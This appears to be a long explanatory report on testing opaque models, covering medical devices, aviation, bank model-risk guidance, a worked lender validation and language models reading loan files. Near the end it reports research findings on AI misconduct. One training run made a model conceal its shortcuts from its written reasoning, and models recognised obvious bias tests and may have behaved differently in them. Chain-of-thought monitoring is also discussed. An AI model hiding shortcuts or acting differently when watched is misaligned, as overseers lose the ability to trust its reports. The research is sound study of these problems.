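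Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients. A sample that small contains few patients from any minority, so a maker's results for minority groups would be imprecise even if it reported them.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 (55.9%). For another 218 (24.1%), the maker stated that it had done none. Only 28.7% of the reported studies had information on subgroups by sex, and 23.2% by age. Forty-one studies were explicitly prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised.

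A later census of all devices authorised up to 5 December 2025 gives its main result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Improving patient outcomes is a stricter standard than accuracy, because a device may correctly detect a disease without improving anyone's health, for example if doctors would have found it anyway.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found similar gaps in Japan. None of 20 approved products had complete information on patients' sex, age and ethnicity in tests of the software alone, and 16 gave only the number of cases. One of the better reports gave the share of lung nodules the software detected by scanner manufacturer: 69% on Siemens and Canon scans, 67% on Philips and 65% on GE. A hospital with GE scanners could use those figures, but the report did not show whether the software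 worked equally well for women and men.

These studies counted what makers disclosed in public documents. The FDA can see confidential material that the summaries leave out, so it may have a sample size that a summary omits. But a hospital choosing a device often can't judge from the public documents whether the test patients resembled its own.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers traditionally justify software by tracing each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and then testing that code. They can't do this for a neural network, because no particular part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway". In a concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out an alternative called learning assurance. Developers must show that they controlled the data and the training process, and that the finished model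 performs well enough on independent tests, but they don't have to explain each learned value.

Developers first have to define the conditions in which the system will operate. For a camera system that finds runways, these might include daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles. The training and test data must then cover those conditions, including difficult combinations such as low sun on a wet runway. If the data omit a combination, good average results are weak evidence of how the system will behave in it. The same problem arises when a lender never tests unusual combinations of inputs.

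Test evidence only partly makes up for the lack of an explanation of how a model works. EASA's framework also covers human factors, such as what the crew needs to know about an output, and ways to reduce the risk that remains when engineers can't fully understand a model. For example, a second, independent system could check the model to reduce that risk.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the AI Act. The proposal is meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, and possibly in others later. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers systems that assist people or collaborate with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

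Test results may be enough for a pilot deciding whether to trust the runway system on an approach. After an accident, investigators would need to know what the system did on that flight. They would have to recover the camera images and the exact model version, rerun the model, and then vary the images to find out what caused the error.

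## How a reviewer tests a model without seeing inside it

A bank's validators use both records and tests to decide whether the bank can rely on an opaque model. Suppose the example lender wants to replace its scoring formula with a neural network rented from a supplier. The network takes 40 inputs and returns the probability that an applicant will default within two years, and the lender plans to refuse anyone above 12%. The supplier keeps the code secret but lets the lender submit unlimited test cases.

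### From risk rating to test plan

The lender's validator starts by rating how much harm the model could do. The network is complex, an outside firm controls it, and it would decide thousands of applications with no employee involved, so she gives it the highest risk rating, which calls for the fullest review. A model that chose which customers receive a newsletter could pass with a much shorter review.

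She then reads the supplier's design record. The training data are loans that six other lenders made between 2019 and 2023, and the supplier counts a payment at least 90 days late as a default. She compares the borrowers in the training data with the lender's own applicants and notes which kinds of people are rare in the data, because the network's behaviour is least certain for them.

Before she runs any tests, she writes down how she expects the predicted risk to respond to each change, so that she cannot explain away an odd result afterwards. Her expectations could be wrong, so a result outside them is a reason to investigate and not yet proof of a fault. With invented figures, her test sheet might look like this:

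| Change to the inputs | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise utilisation by one percentage point | Risk rises by no more than 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Raise missed payments from 0 to 6, one at a time | Risk rises at every step | Rises up to 3, then falls |
| Raise utilisation and missed payments together | No more than 10 points beyond the two separate effects | 4 points beyond |
| Set income to zero and utilisation to 100% | Risk above 12% | 31% |
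| Mark the payment history as unknown | Risk at least as high as for a clean history | 2 points higher |

### A risk that falls when it should rise

For a typical applicant, the predicted risk rises from 3% with no missed payments to 15% with three, then falls to 8% with four. The lender would refuse her with three missed payments and accept her with four.

The validator thinks the drop may come from unrealistic test cases, because she raised the number of missed payments without changing related inputs, such as the time since the last late payment. She changes those inputs together, and the drop remains. She also considers whether the supplier recodes high numbers before they reach the network, but its staff confirm that it does not.

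She then runs the network on the lender's past loans and compares its predictions with what happened. She also compares them with the outputs of a benchmark model, a second model used as a check. The benchmark here is a simple logistic regression, built in-house by the lender, in which predicted risk can only rise with missed payments.

| Missed payments | Network's predicted risk | Benchmark's predicted risk | Borrowers who defaulted |
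|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| 3 | 15% | 13% | 14% |
| 4 or more | 8% | 21% | 8% (5 of 60) |

The outcomes seem to support the network's predictions, since borrowers with four or more missed payments defaulted less often than borrowers with three. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the first group's true risk had been 21%, the chance of five or fewer defaults among 60 independent borrowers would be less than 1%.

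However, under the lender's old formula, anyone with four missed payments scored at least 58, well above the cut-off of 50. Those 60 people got loans only because employees overrode the score. According to the override log, they had all shown that their missed payments had an innocent cause, such as a bank's mistake or a stay in hospital. The six lenders that provided the supplier's data followed the same practice, according to the supplier's design record. The network had correctly learned that people who pass such a check are fairly safe, but the lender was about to use it to score people nobody had checked.

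The validator found the drop by changing the inputs, but she would have accepted it based on the outcomes alone. She needed the records to learn that the outcomes came from an unusual group.

The validator can now recommend approving, limiting, correcting or rejecting the network. Approving it as it stands would mean lending to almost anyone with four missed payments. Limiting it to applicants with up to three, and sending the rest to an employee, would restore the conditions that produced the data, and the lender can do this without the supplier's help. Correcting it would require the supplier to retrain it so that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise, and the validator would then have to repeat all her tests. She would reject the network if other inputs showed similar faults that the supplier would not fix. She recommends the limit for now and asks for the correction.

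Suppose the lender had already used the network to refuse a loan to a woman with three missed payments. It could truthfully have told her that it would have approved the loan if she had missed four. The review identifies this as a fault in the model, but it does not establish what else contributed to her predicted risk of 15%.

### What US supervisors asked for in 2011

Most of this procedure comes from SR 11-7, guidance that two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued in April 2011. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it with technical changes in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

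The guidance was based on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Validators were generally not supposed to have built the model or to have a stake in its approval. They also needed enough authority to challenge the developers, because otherwise they might find a fault and be unable to stop the launch.

Banks were to make small changes to a model's inputs and settings, where this suited the model, and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. A large response to a small change could mean the model was unstable. Changing several inputs at once could expose unexpected interactions, and extreme values could show where the model stopped working reliably. Management needed a plan for acting on the results. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very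 tight constraints, until the bank had fixed them. If the bank could not fix them within the model's framework, it was to reject the model.

The FDIC text also covers the comparisons in the example. A bank should investigate when a model and its benchmark disagree, without assuming that the model is wrong, and should not take too much comfort when they agree. The network and the lender's regression agree closely for applicants with up to three missed payments, but they could share the same mistakes if the same kinds of people are missing from both datasets. Banks were also to study overrides.

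Banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought. Suppliers were to provide test results, evidence about the design and a clear statement of the model's limits. A bank without full access to the code "may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking". This is unusually direct official support for using tests in place of inspection, but it concerns whether a bank can trust a supplier's model. The guidance did not cover what the bank should tell a customer.

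The guidance also said that documentation should let a person unfamiliar with the model understand how it operates, what it assumes and where its limits are. The supplier of the rented network could document its assumptions and limits, and could describe its structure and training. But no one could write an explanation that would let such a person follow how the network turned an applicant's inputs into an output.

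### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance with a much shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The table compares the old text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the inputs | Small, joint and extreme changes | No mention of sensitivity analysis by name |
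| Models whose theory is hard to assess | Further testing and comparison with alternatives | "Interpretability measures or benchmarking" may be more practical |
| Documentation | Enough detail for a stranger to understand the model | "Adequate" documentation supports risk management |
| Models from suppliers | More reliance on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking if the code is unavailable | Banks should understand the design, data and performance, and monitor the results |
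| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

Generative AI produces new content such as text, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. The rented network does neither, so the new guidance still covers it. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to complex quantitative methods, which excludes simple rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A rule that refuses bankrupt applicants before scoring would probably fall outside the guidance, although it decides some applications by itself.

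The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They add in a footnote that they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The Federal Reserve text does not define "interpretability measures". Changing inputs and watching the output would presumably count, and so would Shapley values. But a bank could also meet the description with a single ranking of the network's inputs by importance. Missed payments would rank near the top, but the ranking would not show the drop at four missed payments. The word "or" also allows a bank to choose benchmarking alone. That bank would have found the disagreement at four missed payments, but might then have used the outcomes to resolve it in the network's favour.

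In the same announcement, described in its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and a booklet on model risk for its examiners. The booklet had dealt with opacity more directly than SR 11-7. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it required someone to determine whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use when its conceptual soundness was difficult to evaluate. The new guidance has no equivalent. The OCC said that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

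The Consumer Bankers Association had asked the government, in *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), for an "innovation-centric" approach that would weigh controls against the benefits of AI. The law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as law, though many considered it too prescriptive and unclear in important places. On this reading, the agencies have returned guidance to its proper role, and banks can focus on the models that matter most.

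However, model risk managers wanted to keep the old text, according to the Risk.net news article *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*, which quotes one executive saying "nobody knows what to do". They had reason to value it, because a validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could point to a passage that examiners took seriously. Another law firm's comparison, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), finds that the agencies dropped the detailed material on overrides and benchmarking procedures and put less emphasis on validators' independence. In the example, the override log showed the cause of the fault, and the validator needed enough independence to report it.

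Commentators also disagree about what the agencies meant by excluding newer AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work out many of the problems themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* replies that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that existing duties still apply. It also suggests that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models, while the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad ones. The agencies wrote that models are essential to banks' competitiveness, but they did not list failure to use a model among the risks to manage.

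The new text makes the tests easier to skip, but they are no less useful, and a careful bank can keep doing everything it did before. Lenders of any size must still give refused applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B.

### Waivers for better models

In September 2025, before the US change, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues identified a problem common to several countries' rules. Supervisors ask firms to review risky models more intensively, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. Supervisors therefore demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Close scrutiny of an opaque model in an important role is sensible, so this does not mean the rules are mistaken. But the scrutiny achieves nothing if the reviewer can only ask for an explanation that nobody can produce.

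They suggest that a supervisor could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs across scenarios with substantially different inputs. The supervisor could go further and grant a waiver to a clearly better model that falls only slightly short of the supervisor's explainability standard, depending on how risky the model's use is.

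Besides frequent stability tests and human oversight, the bank might need continuous monitoring of outputs, stronger data controls and circuit breakers that automatically halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations. Outsiders could run some of the stability tests. For uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly once a flaw appeared.

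Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter minimum on the result. Such a minimum limits the damage from a wrong answer even if nobody understands how the model produced it.

In this example, the value of these safeguards depends on their details. The network's drop at four missed payments is stable, so it would pass any test of repeatability. A circuit breaker that reacts to defaults could take up to two years to detect the new borrowers, though one that reacts to unusual inputs or a jump in approvals could work sooner. Human oversight would help if employees reviewed everyone with four or more missed payments, but the lender would know to require that only after finding the fault. Testing the network against the benchmark on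 past loans would favour the waiver, because the network predicted the 60 unusual borrowers much better than the benchmark did. The scenarios with different inputs are therefore the most valuable part of the proposal, if the supervisor or an outside tester chooses them.

### How other supervisors treat opaque models

A 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors offers insurers several options. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, these include using only simple models, or keeping complex ones to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The latter reverses the roles in the example, because the opaque model becomes the benchmark and an interpretable one makes the decision. The insurer could then investigate disagreements without explaining the opaque model's output to a customer.

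An insurer could also use a complex model with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, it could consider a simpler model instead. For highly complex systems that cannot reach the desired level of explainability, the association recommends that insurers consider guardrails and human oversight, much as the European insurance authority does in its Opinion. As summarised, this route does not require the model to outperform simpler ones first, so in that respect it is easier than the proposed waiver.

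Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has kept a more structured approach than the US agencies. OSFI's *Backgrounder* says its final Guideline E-23 covers AI and machine learning as well as traditional models. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions and prohibits no type of model, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*. Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use* explains that each model gets a risk rating, which determines how closely the firm reviews and monitors it, who must approve it and what limits apply. An appendix sets minimum documentation requirements, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements*.

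When firms asked for more specific guidance on suppliers' black-box models, OSFI answered in the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23* that these models should be validated and monitored in proportion to their risk. It also asked firms to set their own criteria for when a model that keeps learning has materially changed. Without such criteria, a supplier's model could drift away from the version the validator tested while its name and version number stayed the same.

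Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The guidelines cover the generative and agentic systems that the US agencies left out. The oversight requirements start in October 2027, and the controls over a system's life cycle start in October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026).

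The draft guidelines scaled explainability, testing and other controls to a system's impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank that used the rented network only as a second opinion could therefore have applied lighter controls than one that let it decide applications. The final guidelines keep firms accountable for AI that outsiders develop or operate, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

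These supervisors would treat the lender's rented network quite differently. The table includes Japan and the United Arab Emirates, whose rules Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also reviewed.

| Supervisor | Approach to a supplier's opaque model |
|---|---|
| United States, 2011 | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking |
| United States, 2026 | Develop an understanding of the model and monitor it, under guidance that is not enforceable |
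| Japan | Validation may have to use the best information available |
| Canada | Validate and monitor in proportion to the risk |
| Singapore | The firm remains accountable, with controls in proportion to the risk |
| United Arab Emirates | A model that the firm does not fully understand is unfit for purpose |

The Emirates' rule gives suppliers a strong incentive to disclose more, because a bank that cannot learn enough about a model must not use it. But if "fully understood" means someone can follow the network from inputs to output, even complete disclosure would not make the model acceptable. If the phrase means the bank understands the model's design, data, behaviour and limits, the Emirates' rule may be closer to Canada's than the wording suggests. Either way, a bank there could not use good test results to make up for not understanding its supplier's model.

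### The Apple Card investigation

A regulator's review of one lender shows what this kind of evidence can achieve. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Other customers made similar complaints, and New York's financial regulator investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions.

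For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records and written answers from Apple and the bank, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained. It also obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applications made between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints.

The investigators analysed the data with regression, a statistical method that can compare outcomes for men and women while holding other recorded characteristics equal. Suppose everyone with a mortgage in their own name gets a credit limit of $8,000 and everyone else gets $2,000. If two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women have such a mortgage, the average limit is $6,000 for men and $4,000 for women. A regression that accounts for mortgages would find no remaining difference between men and women.

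The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The records described a programme for keeping prohibited characteristics out of the bank's lending policy and statistical model. The couples who complained typically had different credit scores, and in some cases only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

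This is good evidence of how the bank treated men and women overall, and the investigators could get it without tracing the model's calculations. However, the New York State Department of Financial Services did not publish which characteristics it held equal or the size of any remaining difference, so outsiders cannot check the analysis. The choice of characteristics matters because, in the mortgage example, the same data show a $2,000 gap or no gap depending on which ones are held equal. The Department also warned that income, assets and credit history can reflect past discrimination even when a lender may lawfully use them.

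The average result could not settle any one person's complaint, so the Department asked the bank to explain its decisions for everyone who had complained to the Department about discrimination. For each person, the bank identified factors such as credit score, income, debt, utilisation and missed payments. The Department judged that the decisions appeared consistent with the bank's credit policy and that none of the factors was unlawful.

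The report does not mention any test in which investigators changed a complainant's inputs and reran the model. The bank's list of factors showed that it had a lawful account of each decision. Without such a test, the list did not show how much each factor had lowered a particular limit, or what limit the person would have received with a different history. The bank also had an interest in the answer, and a rerun with one input changed would have let the Department check the bank's account against the model.

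The Department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. It noted that the law required lenders to explain refusals but not credit limits, so a woman with a surprisingly low limit had no right to an explanation. The bank had also made new customers wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped after the complaints.

In June 2020, Apple and the bank introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying down card debt, and approves those who complete them satisfactorily. This promise is more useful than an ordinary counterfactual explanation because it does not depend on the lender's model and cut-off staying the same. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

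Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed the files of the two women whose cases started the controversy and raised their limits to match their husbands'. The Department did not report which factors had produced the original limits or why the bank's second review came out differently.

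## Language models that read case files

A loan file may contain an employer's letter, bank statements and an employee's notes. A large language model can read all of it and recommend a decision. Such a model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. It usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same file can lead to an approval in one run and a refusal in the next. The tests described so far change numbers and depend on the same input always producing the same score, so they need adapting.

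### Small changes in a text

An analyst can lower utilisation by five percentage points, but a letter has no equivalent unit. The possible changes are of different kinds, and a changed decision means something different for each:

| Change to the file | Example | What a different decision would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a sentence | "She missed two payments" becomes "She failed to make two payments" | The model responds to phrasing, which is a fault |
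| Reorder the documents | The payslips come before the bank statements instead of after them | The model responds to position, which is also a fault |
| Alter a relevant fact | Two missed payments become one | Reasonable if approval becomes more likely, suspicious if it becomes less likely |
| Alter an irrelevant fact | The applicant has a different name | The model may be discriminating |

The same fact can appear in several places in a case file. If the analyst changes the number of missed payments on the summary page but leaves in a letter apologising for two missed payments, the file contradicts itself. The test then has the same weakness as one that changes only one of two correlated inputs.

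The analyst also has to choose how to express a fact. A file can indicate race with a label, a name or a neighbourhood. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. A lender that tests only explicit labels can't assume that names would have the same effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked models to rank four candidates at a time. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, about as much as the largest difference between demographic groups on the same task. Two alternative wordings of the instructions made no detectable difference.

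### Running the same file again

Before testing how changes to a case file affect a model's decision, a reviewer needs to know how often the decision varies when the file stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented patient cases ten times each through a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, which made six yes-or-no decisions about each patient. Two runs of the same case gave different answers 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for whether to move the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor supplier predicted it.

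Users can often reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, to zero. This made three of the four models on the researchers' own computer fully repeatable. A model hosted by an outside company still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. One likely cause is that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

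A firm can also run each file through the model five times and accept the majority decision, which removed 39% of the variation in the main model. A lender has to test whichever approach it uses for real decisions, because a test at temperature zero does not describe a system that makes its choices at random.

Randomness also limits what anyone can tell a refused applicant. Suppose a model would approve her file in 70 of 100 runs, but the lender ran it once and got a refusal. Changing facts in the file can show what raises or lowers the approval rate, but not why that run ended in refusal, because the same file can produce either result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce.

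### Comparing two versions of a file

A test of one fact can proceed as follows:

1. Take a real case and write two versions of the file that differ only in that fact. For example, the applicant has a permanent job in one version and a temporary job in the other.
2. Use the same model version, instructions and settings as for real decisions.
3. Run both versions many times in a random order, so that if the supplier updates the model during the test, the update affects both.
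4. Compare the approval rates and calculate how large a gap chance alone could produce.
5. Repeat the test with other cases.

Suppose the model approves the version with the permanent job in 70 of 100 runs and the other in 55 of 100. The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the reviewer repeated the test, is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points

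The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from about 2 to 28 points. The temporary job therefore probably lowers this applicant's chances, but the effect could be trivial or very large. With only 20 runs of each version and the same approval rates, the interval would run from about −15 to 45, and the reviewer could not tell whether the job lowers or raises the applicant's chances.

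A reviewer should compare the approval rates for the two versions, which keep the direction and full size of the effect, rather than count how often the decision changes between them. That count is surprisingly insensitive. If the true approval rates are 70% for the permanent job and 55% for the temporary one, one run of each version will give different decisions 48% of the time. But two runs of the same version will also differ 42% of the time for the permanent job and 49.5% for the temporary one, or about 46% on average. The 15-point effect adds only about two points to the rate of changed decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that an effect always adds its square, here 0.15² = 0.0225.

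To find out whether the model generally counts temporary jobs against applicants, the reviewer needs many pairs of files, because repeated runs of one file give no information about other applicants. One run of each version is enough. McNemar's test ignores the pairs in which both versions got the same decision and checks whether the remaining pairs favor one version more often than chance would explain. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the model approves only the permanent-job version in 60 and only the temporary-job version in 30. If the type of job made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

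Reviewers who test many facts must also allow for false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about two in 36 comparisons and about 69 in 1,386.

### What the experiments found

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which the researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, combining two stated races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested interest rates about 0.35 points higher. The researchers also found gaps when they replaced the stated race with names or cities. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap by about 60%.

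An instruction that reduces bias in one model may not work with others. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The models saw each application twice, once with data on its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group, and once with data on a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. Telling this model to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusal rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

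The files contained no credit scores, so the neighbourhood may have had more influence than it would in a complete file. The two versions also differed slightly in neighbourhood income. All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the much larger models that a bank would be more likely to use.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested larger and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for false positives. To check their method, they added artificial gaps to some of the results. They measured an added gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, so the models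 could still have small biases.

The form of the test may also have affected the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality, which disguised the comparison. Models may behave more carefully in an obvious test than in ordinary use, so a supervisor has good reason to use disguised files.

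Results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured distinctively Black names, by up to 3.01 points. A test of a current model would therefore be poor evidence in a dispute about how an earlier one treated applicants. In June 2026, for example, a US judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older job applicants.

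In medicine, the choice of model can matter far more than the patient's race or sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, although the study measured opioid decisions less precisely than pain ratings. But the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that tested only for bias could therefore approve two systems that would usually make opposite dosing decisions for this patient.

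Irrelevant facts can affect individual decisions even when the average gap between groups is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing only the name on a résumé changed its score, but not consistently in one group's favour. Such effects cancel out when groups are compared. An applicant whose score fell because of her name would still have been treated arbitrarily, and only comparing her own file under different names could reveal it.

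### The reasons a model writes

Unlike an opaque scoring model, a language model can also write out reasons for its decision, but these may not match what influenced the decision, because the model generates them in the same way as any other text. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it answered that it did not take personal characteristics into account, but their experiment showed that its recommendations depended on race.

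Agarwal and colleagues asked their models to choose reasons for each refusal from the standard list that US mortgage lenders use in their reports to the government. The table gives some of the larger differences, for applications that the model refused in both versions:

| Stated reason | Model and neighbourhoods | Minority version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama 3.1 8B, Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
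| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Other | Mistral 7B, Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The loan was the same percentage of the property's value in both versions, so nothing about the collateral had changed. The credit-history reason is worse, because the files contained no credit history. A lender that copied it into a refusal notice would be citing information that was not in the file, but US law requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. Mistral 7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, so checking only the decisions would have missed the difference in its reasons.

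Another way to test stated reasons is to remove them and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) did this for systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The researchers edited the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. One system explicitly instructed to list everything that would have to change reached 57.7%.

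Some of these failures came from the edits, which another language model made. A clinician who checked a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid. Even so, a patient who acted on the stated reasons would often have faced a second rejection. The same test would work for loans. If a model gives missed payments as the reason for a refusal, the lender can remove them from the file and run the model on the edited file several times.

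The study also proposes a system in which the language model only translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and a separate program uses them to work out whether the patient qualifies. The same calculation produces both the decision and the reasons for it. With GPT-5-mini, this system was more accurate than the alternatives in the study. The language model can still misread a record, but a reviewer can compare each extracted fact with the source. A lender could similarly use a language model to find the number of missed payments in a file, then calculate the score with an open formula.

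Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written after the decision, this text can affect the decision, because the model generates its answer from everything it has already written. But the reasoning may still omit important influences, and training can make such omissions more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

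A model's written reasoning is still useful for finding problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this advantage may not hold under different training methods or in larger models.

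For a loan decision, an employee can check the model's written reasoning against the file and may find, for example, that the model misread two missed payments as four. If the reasoning mentions the applicant's neighbourhood, the lender has a good reason to change the neighbourhood and test the effect, though it should run this test even without such a mention. The lender should keep the reasoning in the decision log as model output, but should not treat it as evidence of why the model made its decision.

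### Design records that the lender cannot write

A lender that rents a language model can document its own instructions, settings and tests, but it usually can't describe the training data or explain why the supplier chose it. The lender also has no target variable to document in the usual sense, because the supplier trained the model to produce text, not to predict defaults. If the model writes that an applicant has a 12% risk of default, the lender has no reason to trust the number until it has compared many such predictions with actual outcomes.

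The lender may not know which version of a model it is using. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that suppliers can update hosted models without changing the name customers use to reach them, and they could not confirm the identity of the two hosted models in their main comparison. They advise measuring the variation again whenever the model may have changed. A lender can also ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep a fixed version available.

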